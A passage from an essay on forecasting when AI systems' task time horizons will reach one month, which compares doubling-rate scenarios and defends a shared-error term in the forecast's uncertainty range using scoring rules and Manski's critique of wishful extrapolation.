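| They double every 4 months until the end of 2026, then every 7 | December 2027 |
| They double every 7 months throughout | March 2029 |

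Both faster and slower growth are plausible. Kwa and colleagues expect that if the trend is changed by training AI models to act as agents, or eventually by automating AI research, it will speed up, while limits on computing power could slow it. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, like the one in the third scenario.

Scenarios are useful when readers face different decisions. Someone who needs a safeguard in place before AI reaches a one-month horizon can plan for the earliest date, while an investor whose project fails if progress is slow can look at the latest. But a reader who has to weigh the consequences of acting early against those of acting late needs probabilities, and will guess them if the forecaster doesn't provide any. Scenarios also reflect the choices of whoever picked them. All four assume that growth continues exponentially after any change, so they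 leave out a plateau.

### The objection that the shared-error term is arbitrary

A critic could object that a forecaster can choose s to produce almost any range, and that a range of 72 to 62,000 hours is uninformative. The example is open to this criticism because the choice of 1.3 rests on one change in one trend, and the table shows how much the dates depend on it.

But leaving the term out sets s to zero, which is the hardest value in the table to defend, because METR's trend had already changed by 1.3 doublings a year. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for extending findings beyond the data with untenable assumptions. He argues that scientists who want the public to trust what they know should also admit what they don't know, and that weaker assumptions can win wider agreement.

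A wide range can still support a decision. With s at 1.3, the chance of a one-month horizon by February 2028 is 83%, which is enough to justify many preparations. The chance of not reaching it by then is about one in six, compared with about one in 3,000 if s is zero. That difference matters a great deal to a company that would go bankrupt if the horizon were not reached by that date.

The critic is right that a forecaster could adjust s after seeing the result, or make it so large that no outcome counts as a failure. Forecasters can prevent later adjustment by publishing s and the reason for it in advance. A logarithmic score discourages an overly large s, because it rewards a forecast for the probability density it gave to the actual outcome, and a very wide range gives every outcome a low density. The forecast without shared error gave the published estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes about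 2.2 times the density that the forecast with shared error did. This is weak evidence for the narrower range, but ten independent outcomes that each favoured it by as much would together favour it by more than 2,000 to one.
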